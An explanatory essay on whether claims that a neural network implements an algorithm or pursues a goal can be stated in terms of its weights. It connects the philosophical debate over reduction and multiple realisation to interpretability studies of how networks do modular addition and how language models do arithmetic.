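# Can claims that a neural network runs an algorithm or pursues a goal be stated in terms of its weights?

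## What it means to state such a claim mechanistically

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying the parts inside it that produce its behavior. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than a programmer. Researchers often describe trained networks in terms borrowed from programming or human action, saying that a network implements an algorithm, plans, or has a goal. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over whether statements about minds can be translated into statements about brains. Whether statements about a network's algorithms or goals can be translated into statements about its weights is a newer form of that question, and most of the distinctions needed to discuss it come from the earlier debate.

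A small network trained to add hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 7 plus 8 makes 3, could do so by rotating angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 and 8 become 210 and 240 degrees, which add up to 450 degrees. That is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The claim that the network adds this way requires at least that some of its weights give each hour a position on a circle, that others combine two such positions into the position for the summed angle, and that the last ones give the highest score to the hour at that position. The network's answer must also depend on these steps. There are only 144 possible questions, so the network could have memorised the answers instead. If its answers come from a memorised table, the claim is false even if the hours are also arranged on a circle elsewhere in the network.

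Even this short list leaves open how round the circle must be, whether the claim still holds if the rotation is slightly wrong for a few pairs of hours, and whether a network that also in some sense rotates, but with a quite different arrangement of numbers, counts as doing the same thing.

### The parts of a network

Weights are the numbers that training sets. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and a given input, so they change with the input. A neuron multiplies each activation it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the total to produce its own activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layers before it. Language models also contain attention heads, which compute, at each position in a text, how much to draw on other positions and what to carry over from them.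 A circuit is a group of such parts, connected by weights, that together perform a recognisable job.

Programmers choose the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, but training determines what those parts end up doing. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) emphasises that interpretability researchers are looking for this learned structure, which need not match the network's visible parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that single neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond to any one role, and that a neuron can respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons' activations.

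Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, consider an explanation mechanistic if it identifies entities and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. A mechanistic statement about a network specifies which parts exist, what each does and how they combine, in terms of weights or activations. "It adds by rotating angles" is not yet such a statement, because it describes a procedure without specifying the parts that carry it out.

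### Levels, and the rules that join them

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. In a 2024 paper that proposes that interpretability researchers adopt this scheme, He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrate it with a supermarket cash register. At the level of the task, the register adds. At the level of the algorithm, it follows a particular procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the least significant and carrying to the next column; Roman numerals would require a different procedure. At the level of implementation, gears or silicon circuits carry out the steps.

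For the clock network, the task is adding hours, rotation and table lookup are competing algorithms for it, and the weights are the implementation. The chip is a level further down, but the same weights give the same answers on different chips, and interpretability researchers stop at the weights. The claim about rotation therefore belongs to the middle level, and it needs an explanation of how the algorithm relates to the weights.

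Philosophers of science call such a connection a bridge principle: a rule that links a higher-level term to conditions stated in lower-level terms. The idea goes with Ernest Nagel's account of reduction from 1961, in which one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's laws together with bridge principles. The standard example is temperature, which in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, wrote the scheme out in symbols. Let a law of the higher-level science be

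S₁x → S₂x

which one can read as "every S₁ situation brings about an S₂ situation". To reduce it, one needs two bridge laws and a law of the lower-level science:

S₁x ⇌ P₁x and S₂x ⇌ P₂x

P₁x → P₂x

For the clock network, S₁ is "adds by rotating angles", and S₂ might be "gets sums right that were not in its training data", which a network that had memorised a table would not be expected to do. P₁ is a condition on the weights, and P₂ is a condition on the outputs those weights produce. The link from P₁ to P₂ is arithmetic here rather than a law of nature, so anyone can in principle check it, which is an advantage over studying brains.

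The difficulty is in the double arrow. It requires every network that meets the condition on weights to add by rotation, which sounds reasonable, and also requires every network that adds by rotation to meet the condition.

### One kind, many forms

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states* (first published in 1967), argued against the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. He pointed out that defenders of this view must specify a physical-chemical state that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. Mammal, reptile and octopus brains must all be capable of that state, and the brain of a creature that cannot feel pain must not be. The theory would be false if even one psychological term, such as "hungry", applied to both mammals and octopuses but corresponded to a different physical state in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a term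 exists, but not certain, because the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and came out nearly identical, and brains might conceivably have done the same.

This is called multiple realisation, where one higher-level kind has physically different lower-level forms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which relies on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

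There is an obvious way out. Why not define "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single physical state and identify hunger with that? Putnam said that nobody had to take this seriously, and left it there. Fodor supplied a reason, and extended the argument to every science other than physics. His example was money. Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, concerns monetary exchanges, and people have made those with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event. But a bridge principle that covered them all would have to take the form

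Sx ⇌ P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx

and Fodor denied that this could be a law. It is a law, he wrote, that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. It does not follow that there is a law by which sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. Stringing kinds together with "or" does not make a new kind. A law would also have to cover all the money there could be, whereas a list, however patiently compiled, covers only the money there has been.

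Fodor's account also explains how higher-level laws can have exceptions even if the lowest-level laws have none. A higher-level state can take several lower-level forms, and occasionally one of them doesn't produce the result that the others do. Similarly, a network might add by rotation and still get a few sums wrong because its circle is distorted. The network's underlying arithmetic explains those errors, so the claim that it adds by rotation can stand as a generalisation with known failures.

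Near the end of the paper, Fodor asked why the kinds of the other sciences should not "cross-classify" the kinds of physics. Two ways of sorting the same items cross-classify when each joins some items that the other separates, so neither is a finer version of the other. For example, sorting a steel spoon, a wooden spoon and a steel knife by use puts the two spoons together, while sorting them by material puts the steel spoon with the knife.

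A lower-level description that fits things of two different higher-level kinds is a worse problem than multiple realisation, though the two often occur together. If the only objects are spoons, anyone who knows what a thing is made of knows what it is for. That stops being true once there is a knife made of the same material as one of the spoons. Fodor's own gloss, that different neural structures can serve one psychological function, covers only the spoons. A bridge principle can cover spoons of two materials by joining the materials with "or", but the only way to distinguish the knife from the spoon is to add detail to the lower-level description. The same problem would arise for networks if a part, perhaps a circle of positions in the weights, appeared in networks running different algorithms. Putnam had already remarked that one physical system can realise many abstract machines at once,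 and he and John Searle later developed this into the charge that claims about computation are trivial.

### Three replies

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental kinds have many physical forms and concluded that one should reduce them one form at a time. Each type of physical structure has its own bridge principle, a law that systems of that type have the mental property if and only if they have a certain physical property. Human pain and reptile pain therefore have different principles. Kim argued that anyone who builds a system with a mental property is committed to such a principle. To control both when a state occurs and when it does not, the builder needs a physical condition that is necessary and sufficient in that system, even if the condition is that any one of several mechanisms is present. Temperature is a precedent for this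 kind of reduction. It is one thing in a gas and another in a solid or a plasma, and even a vacuum can have one, yet philosophers of science treat it as a textbook case of reduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out.

Kim used jade to argue that we can't always generalise from one physical form of a kind to another. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have seen millions of pieces of green jade and then learn that every one was jadeite. We now have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so "jade is green" was never one well-confirmed law. A category defined with "or" can still support generalisations, as "African or non-African emerald" does, but jadeite and nephrite are not alike in the way that would let us project from one to the other. Kim then asked why pain should be any different.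 If its physical forms are as varied as Putnam and Fodor maintained, a generalisation about pain that holds in humans gives us no reason to expect it to hold in Martians. Kim accepted that the science of pain would then break up into local sciences.

This seems to me the most useful of the replies for neural networks, because it turns a metaphysical worry into advice about evidence.

Someone who has examined fifty clock networks with the same layout, and found a rotation in all of them, has learned something about that layout, but the finding may not hold for a different one. There is also a weaker requirement than Kim's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that Nagel's derivations need only one-way conditionals from the lower level to the higher. A proof that any network with certain weights adds by rotation would be worth having even if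 other networks carry out the rotation differently.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, questioned whether the premise rested on a fair comparison. Philosophers had classified mental states coarsely, so that human and octopus hunger counted as the same state, but brain states finely, so that any difference in tissue counted as a difference in kind. The two hungers also differ if classified more finely, in what the animal seeks and how it seeks it, and the brains are alike if classified more coarsely. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century map of the cortex used one numbering for all 55 species it drew on, and neuroscientists still apply findings from macaques to humans. Bechtel and Mundale concluded that multiple realisation looks far less plausible when mental states and brain states are classified at the same level of detail.

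The complaint about mismatched grain is fair, but matching the grain only helps up to a point. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, observe that no anatomical notion of a brain area covers an artificial network. If we define the prefrontal cortex as whatever handles executive function, a network may have one, but the "brain area" is then a functional kind with many physical forms, and the original problem returns at a lower level. Similarly, if we define "a rotation circuit" as whatever weights perform rotation, the resulting bridge principle is true but uninformative. Williams and colleagues hold that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that a division should be judged by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. If so, researchers may choose their grain, but they should choose it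 before they examine the network.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisation is common. They argue that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, they require that two systems perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and that the differences contribute to their performing the same function. Camera eyes and compound eyes meet this test. Ferrets whose visual input was surgically rerouted to the auditory cortex fail it because, although they could see, they saw worse than normal ferrets, so the function was not the same. Critics think this test is too strict. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that it would probably exclude many cases in which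 a living system maintains a function despite changes in its parts, which are the cases biologists find interesting.

Two networks can have different weights without realising a computation in different ways. If we renumber the neurons within a layer and move their weights along with them, the list of weights changes but the computation doesn't, so this shouldn't count as a second realisation. Researchers can investigate whether genuine cases of multiple realisation exist far more easily in networks than in animals, because they can train the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights and compare the results. The answer matters to mechanistic interpretability. He et al. list among the field's main assumptions that features (the meaningful properties a network represents) and circuits are universal across models, which would mean that multiple realisation is not widespread.

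### Why the details still matter

McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realisation, the idea from Putnam and Fodor that an algorithm can take many forms, supports ontological autonomy but not methodological autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that the higher-level kind is not identical with any lower-level kind, and that generalisations about it are worth stating in their own right. Methodological autonomy means that one can and must study the higher level without looking at the lower. On their account, the form an algorithm takes in a particular network can still be relevant, even though the algorithm could take other forms.

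They illustrate this with chess. A pawn may be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, and the material is irrelevant to a player who knows the rules. But for an observer who has to work out the rules by watching, the matching size and shape of the pieces in the front row are a valuable clue. Coconuts might not provide that clue, but it is still useful where it is present. Whether the lower level helps depends on whether this particular realisation is legible, not on how many others are possible.

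McGrath and Russin use this against Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's well-known 1988 argument that neural networks could at best implement a symbolic architecture, and so psychologists had nothing to learn from them. They reply that the argument conflates two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, someone has specified every step beforehand, so the implementation can add nothing. In the looser sense that cognitive scientists mostly use, the idea to be implemented, such as compositional syntax, is only partly specified, and a network may implement it in a way that leads linguists to revise it. They concede that this shows only that the details of an implementation can matter, not that they must.

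Interpretability researchers have to infer a network's algorithm from clues, such as a circle in its weights. Examining the weights may also show that "adds by rotating angles" is too crude a description of what any network does.

### One network or every network

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the string 1 1 2 contains two types of numeral and three tokens. Fodor used the distinction between types and tokens to separate two doctrines. Token physicalism holds that every event the sciences describe is a physical event. Type physicalism holds, roughly, that every property in their laws is a physical property. Multiple realisation threatens the second, stronger doctrine. The token doctrine is automatically true of networks, since every step of the computation is arithmetic on weights and activations.

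A token translation states which facts about one particular network's weights or activations make the higher-level claim true. A type translation states one condition that covers every network the higher-level term applies to. Kim's local reductions lie in between, with one condition for each family of networks. Fodor thought the main point of reduction was to show the mechanisms by which particular events come to obey higher-level laws, rather than to match higher-level kinds with lower-level kinds. A token translation can show those mechanisms.

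To say that these weights amount to rotation, a researcher also needs a standard for rotation that other weights could fail. Otherwise the translation only redescribes the weights, and nothing could refute it. The standard might specify which intermediate quantities a network must compute and how its output must change when someone alters them, without mentioning weights. Networks with quite different weights could then meet it. Fodor similarly held that neurally different events can belong to one psychological kind, provided they share the properties psychologists use to classify them.

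Claims about weights also apply more broadly than claims about activations. "These weights place the twelve hours on a circle" describes something that stays the same for every input, whereas "When the input is 7 and 8, this direction in the second layer carries the angle for 3" describes the network's state on one input, and checking a hundred inputs tests such claims only for those hundred. Because the weights and the input together determine the activations, a full account of the weights would yield every fact about activations. Observed activations may not identify the weights, since different weights can produce the same activations on every input that anyone has tried. Claims about activations usually also interpret what the activations represent. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state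 represents. Evidence that a direction exists and affects the output does not by itself establish its content.

One can define a goal by behaviour, as the outcome that best predicts what a system does across many situations, or by internal structure, as an outcome that the system represents and uses to choose its actions. A network could meet either definition without meeting the other, so anyone translating "it pursues this goal" into a claim about weights has to specify first which definition they mean.

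## Modular addition: one task, several proposed algorithms

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where the number of hours is the modulus. The task is small enough that researchers can test a network on every possible input, and networks trained on it are among the most closely studied. Even so, researchers have revised their account of which algorithm these networks run at least twice since 2023.

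### Rotation by trigonometry

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. It had one layer of attention heads followed by one layer of 512 neurons. For each question, it gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and chose the answer with the highest one. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training questions, but it did badly on the test questions for about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its test accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

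Nanda and colleagues then worked out an algorithm from the weights. It starts with the embedding, a table of weights that turns each input number into a list of activations. This embedding placed the numbers on several circles at once. On the circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The middle of the network then produces the coordinates of the sum, according to the usual identities:

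cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights combine these with the coordinates of each candidate answer c to give cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One circle would leave very little margin, since the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. The network added up cosines at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

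The weights fit this description closely. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for all of the map from neurons to logits except a remainder with less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along each of those directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

To check that the network's answers depended on this structure, Nanda and colleagues ablated (deleted) parts of the computation and measured the loss, which rises as the answers get worse. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, and removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. A memorised table should not behave like this, because its contents would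 be spread across all the frequencies.

Repeating the same deletions during training showed when the rotation appeared. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The rotation then built up until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on the test questions stayed poor. The memorised answers faded only after that. For thousands of passes, the network was partly a lookup table and partly a rotation, so there was no single answer to which algorithm it was running.

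This is a good token translation for the finished network, and the results were broadly similar for other moduli and depths. However, the identities require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present but did not isolate the step that computes them, so the translation has a gap in the middle.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second way to fill that gap. They named the rotation algorithm the Clock and compared two transformers that added modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply because a head scales what it carries over from a position by an amount that depends on the inputs. In the other, they held the attention constant, so the network added the two embeddings before passing them to the neurons. This second transformer could not multiply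 in the way the Clock seemed to need, but it had learned the same circles.

They proposed that this second network used a different procedure, the Pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, keep its distance from the centre, and compare the result with each candidate answer.

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 and 6 are at 240 and 180 degrees. Their midpoint is at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The pair 1 and 1 also adds to 2. Its midpoint is at 30 degrees, directly across the circle from 210, and doubling that also gives 60 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

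Neurons can double an angle without multiplying anything. Each neuron in these networks passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The approximation is crude, giving 0.37 at 210 degrees where the true value is 0.5, but more neurons at other angles improve it. In a simpler network without attention, Zhong and colleagues read off the weights of the 44 neurons associated with one circle and found that their combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle.

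The two procedures predict different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8+6 it is cos 30°, or 0.87, so the Pizza gives the right answer with slightly lower scores. The factor is cos 90°, or zero, for 1+7, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. A single circle therefore gives every answer to 1+7 the same score, and the same happens for 2+8 and 3+9.

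Several circles are therefore needed. With a modulus of 12 they can't all be of the same kind, because any circle that separates 8 from 2 also puts 1 opposite 7. Zhong and colleagues found that Pizza circles often come with a companion that would solve this problem. The companion doubles all the angles, so 1 and 7 both land at 60 degrees, and the output weights then favour the opposite point, 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock. The companion also favours 8 for 1+1, which is wrong, but there the main circle is at full strength and can outweigh it. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and main circles of different frequencies can compensate for most of each other's weak spots. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 99.7% with its three main ones.

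Zhong and colleagues built two measures to tell the procedures apart. Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's responses to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If the network adds the embeddings first, the two responses must be the same. In the Clock, they generally differ because the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

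They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock might well have accepted 75% as a decent fit with some noise.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. The architecture did not fully determine the algorithm, however. After several tries, they trained a wide transformer with full attention that counted as a Pizza on both measures. They also thought that some networks might be hybrids, with circles of both types. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers had clean circles.

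In an appendix, *The Clock and the Pizza* classifies an algorithm as a Pizza if its output contains the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, whatever circuit produces it. The paper proves that any symmetric combination of the four coordinates contains a factor of this form. This criterion is a usable bridge principle, but it mainly detects that the network added its inputs before doing anything else with them.

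### One abstract algorithm

If "Clock" and "Pizza" are different algorithms, then networks solve modular addition in more than one way, and the hope that they converge on the same circuits looks doubtful. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the two implement the same algorithm.

They began with individual neurons. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to

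cos(w(a−s)) + cos(w(b−t))

where s and t are the values of a and b that drive that neuron hardest. The neuron then raises the logits of answers near s+t. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron, and they found it in transformers with either kind of attention and in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neurons with no attention heads.

They then connected simple neurons to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, the remainders on division by those numbers identify the answer. For example, a twelve-hour clock has modulus 12, which is 3 times 4. The sum 8+6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and a neuron can pick one out.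 A neuron of frequency 4 turns 120 degrees per hour, so it responds equally to 2, 5, 8 and 11.

This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues replaced cosets with approximate cosets. On the twelve-hour clock, a neuron of frequency 5 turns 150 degrees per hour, so 5 and 7 land nearest to 0, while 1 lands almost on the opposite side. A neuron of this frequency that responds most to 0 also responds positively to 5, 7, 2 and 10, and these five numbers form an approximate coset. In the proposed algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, a network uses a handful of frequencies. At each frequency, it has neurons that respond when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset. The network adds up their contributions, and the correct answer lies where the cosets overlap.

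The number of frequencies required is small. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit will exceed every other one by more than δm, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. For Nanda and colleagues' modulus of 113, the formula gives six. Their network used five, which is consistent with the bound because six frequencies are sufficient but not necessary. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with a single layer of neurons and no trained embedding, which used nearly every available frequency.

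In the unifying account, an approximate coset can be a run of any length, so any neuron that follows a cosine and cuts off at zero is active on one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this in their proof, saying that their definition is what makes the argument simple. The theorem about cosets therefore follows almost at once from the claim that the neurons are simple, and the experiments support that claim quite well. In a large range of training conditions, networks stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the actual inputs to their neurons with the fitted cosines. A network that had memorised a table would fail this test, but a Clock and a Pizza would both pass, because the account leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

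McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. They also point out that earlier papers had used "algorithm" for what one circuit does at one frequency, whereas they use it for the strategy of the whole network. On that reading, part of the disagreement was about a word. They had started from a stricter hypothesis, that networks would use exact cosets wherever the modulus had factors, and loosened it when networks with such moduli used other frequencies too. (With a modulus of 66, networks did favour frequencies that share a factor with it.)

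### The original networks re-examined

The Clock and the Pizza still imply different things about what reaches the neurons. If attention multiplies, as in the Clock, all pairs with the same sum should arrive as a single point on a circle. If attention only adds, as in the Pizza, the pairs should be spread over a disc, at varying distances from the centre.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, checked this on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted the input each group received. Both the Pizza and Clock networks showed a disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when a was close to b, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as characteristic of the Pizza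 algorithm.

They compared these with two multilayer perceptrons. MLP-Add passes on only the sum of the two embeddings, and it also produced a disc. MLP-Concat places the embeddings end to end, so the neurons receive both in full. It produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, spanning four directions that each held about a quarter of the variance. On the torus, a sets the position around one circle and b sets the position around the other.

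Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved why these shapes appear. In a simple neuron, s and t set the phases of the two cosines. If the phases match in every neuron, the inputs form a disc, and if they are independent, the inputs form a torus. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. Neither case can produce a circle, so they concluded that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice". They also trained 703 networks of each of the four designs and compared which pairs (a, b) activated neurons most. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the two transformer designs were 0.03 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from MLP-Concat.

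This refutes the claim that ordinary attention does the multiplying and the neurons receive a finished sum, but it doesn't refute everything that was called "Clock". In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with ordinary attention a few first-layer neurons receive a term that depends on a+b, so attention multiplies a little. Most of Nanda and colleagues' evidence also survives, because they measured the neurons' activations after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two cosines creates the product terms that the identities require. The network still produces cos(w(a+b)), and its answers still depend on it, but the neurons do most of the multiplying that others had attributed to attention.

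Zhong and colleagues' measurements also hold up. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measures over all possible combinations of inputs and answers. The two kinds of transformer overlapped on each measure, so neither always separates them, but they were still far apart on average in gradient symmetricity. The re-analysis has largely settled the factual dispute, which was about where the multiplication happens. Whether two networks with the same first-layer geometry and different gradient symmetricity run "the same algorithm" depends on the level of description, and can't be settled with more data of the same kind.

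The circle in the embedding, which first suggested rotation, is weak evidence about the algorithm. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of why the circle keeps appearing. Under some simplifying assumptions, once the output weights lie in a plane, evenly spaced points on a circle minimise the loss, and the embeddings then move into the same arrangement. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the plane over a layout with more dimensions. If the theory is right, the circle results from the task and the training method, so networks that differ in their later steps will share it.

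### Four designs, sorted more than one way

The four designs give a small worked case of cross-classification.

| Network | Family | How the embeddings reach the neurons | First-layer geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention ("Clock") | Transformer | Combined by learned attention | Disc |
| Constant attention ("Pizza") | Transformer | Added | Disc |
| MLP-Add | Multilayer perceptron | Added | Disc |
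| MLP-Concat | Multilayer perceptron | End to end | Torus |

MLP-Add and MLP-Concat are both multilayer perceptrons, but MLP-Add has the same geometry as the transformers and MLP-Concat has a different one. Neither family nor geometry determines the other, so no bridge principle of the form "multilayer perceptrons represent the pair as …" can be true.

One possible explanation for the conflict is the way the networks are grouped into families. Zhong and colleagues observe that a transformer with constant attention amounts to a multilayer perceptron. Sorting by the third column instead removes most of the conflict, because "added" goes with the disc and "end to end" with the torus. But the wiring still permits more than one outcome. Ordinary attention could weight the two inputs unequally, and MLP-Concat could learn a disc by giving both halves of its input the same weights. The outcome depends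 on training, so the geometry has to be determined from the trained weights rather than the design.

Geometry doesn't settle how to group the networks either. On gradient symmetricity, the two perceptrons are at opposite extremes and the transformers are in between, with the constant-attention transformers closer to those with ordinary attention than to MLP-Add. The approximate Chinese Remainder account puts all four architectures in one group.

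Distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza helps predict what a network will do. Although both networks have the same disc in the first layer, they respond differently when cut down to a single circle. Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Grouping the two together loses this prediction, but it lets a researcher who has found simple neurons in one design expect them in the next.

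The geometry also depends on how the numbers are ordered. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use a messier algorithm than networks that add, because the multiplying networks' weights involved nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates and finds that the network turns multiplication into addition on a clock by adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 have exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents repeat every four steps, so 5 is equivalent to 1, the exponent of 2, and 3 times 4 is 2 modulo 5. In a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, arranging the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies, and the neurons fall into tidy groups.

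Here the arithmetic of multiplication fixes how the numbers are relabelled before anyone looks at the weights. There is therefore little reason to worry that, with enough freedom to relabel the numbers, one could find a clock in any network. That worry is more serious where researchers fit the relabelling to the network.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without researchers choosing the modulus or the design to suit the analysis. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three medium-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 77% to 98% of the sums right.

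Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The period-10 circle tracks the last digit, the period-2 circle tracks whether the number is even, and the line tracks its rough size. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number and inserted a helix fitted to its state for the right number. The logit of the right answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual state for that number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms.

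Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position in the text. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a+b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the logit of the answer. They call this the Clock algorithm.

The name implies more than they showed. They write that they could not isolate how the model gets from the helices of a and b to the helix of a+b, and that step is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. A Pizza also produces circles for a+b, but their radius varies. Their evidence establishes a representation of the inputs, a representation of the sum, and the layers in between, but not how the model combines the inputs.

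Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already given a very different account of some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, they found a circuit that preserved 96% of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with average activations. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough, and most of those followed simple rules. One activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend, for example, on whether an input lies in a certain range. Each rule gives some answers a small boost, and the right answer gets a boost from the most rules. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for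 each operation to such types of rule, counting a neuron as a match if the inputs that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with those the rule predicts. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" and no real algorithm.

The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a circle of period 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be following the line or a circle with a long period. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm for modular addition is also a collection of neurons that each narrow down the answer. They call it one algorithm because a few frequencies generate all the rules. A set of rules seems to count as an algorithm rather than a "bag" if a short formula produces the rules. The evidence for such a formula in language models is mixed. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's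 most important neurons with values from formulas built on the helix, they recovered about 75% of the performance, so the model may also use rules that the formulas miss.

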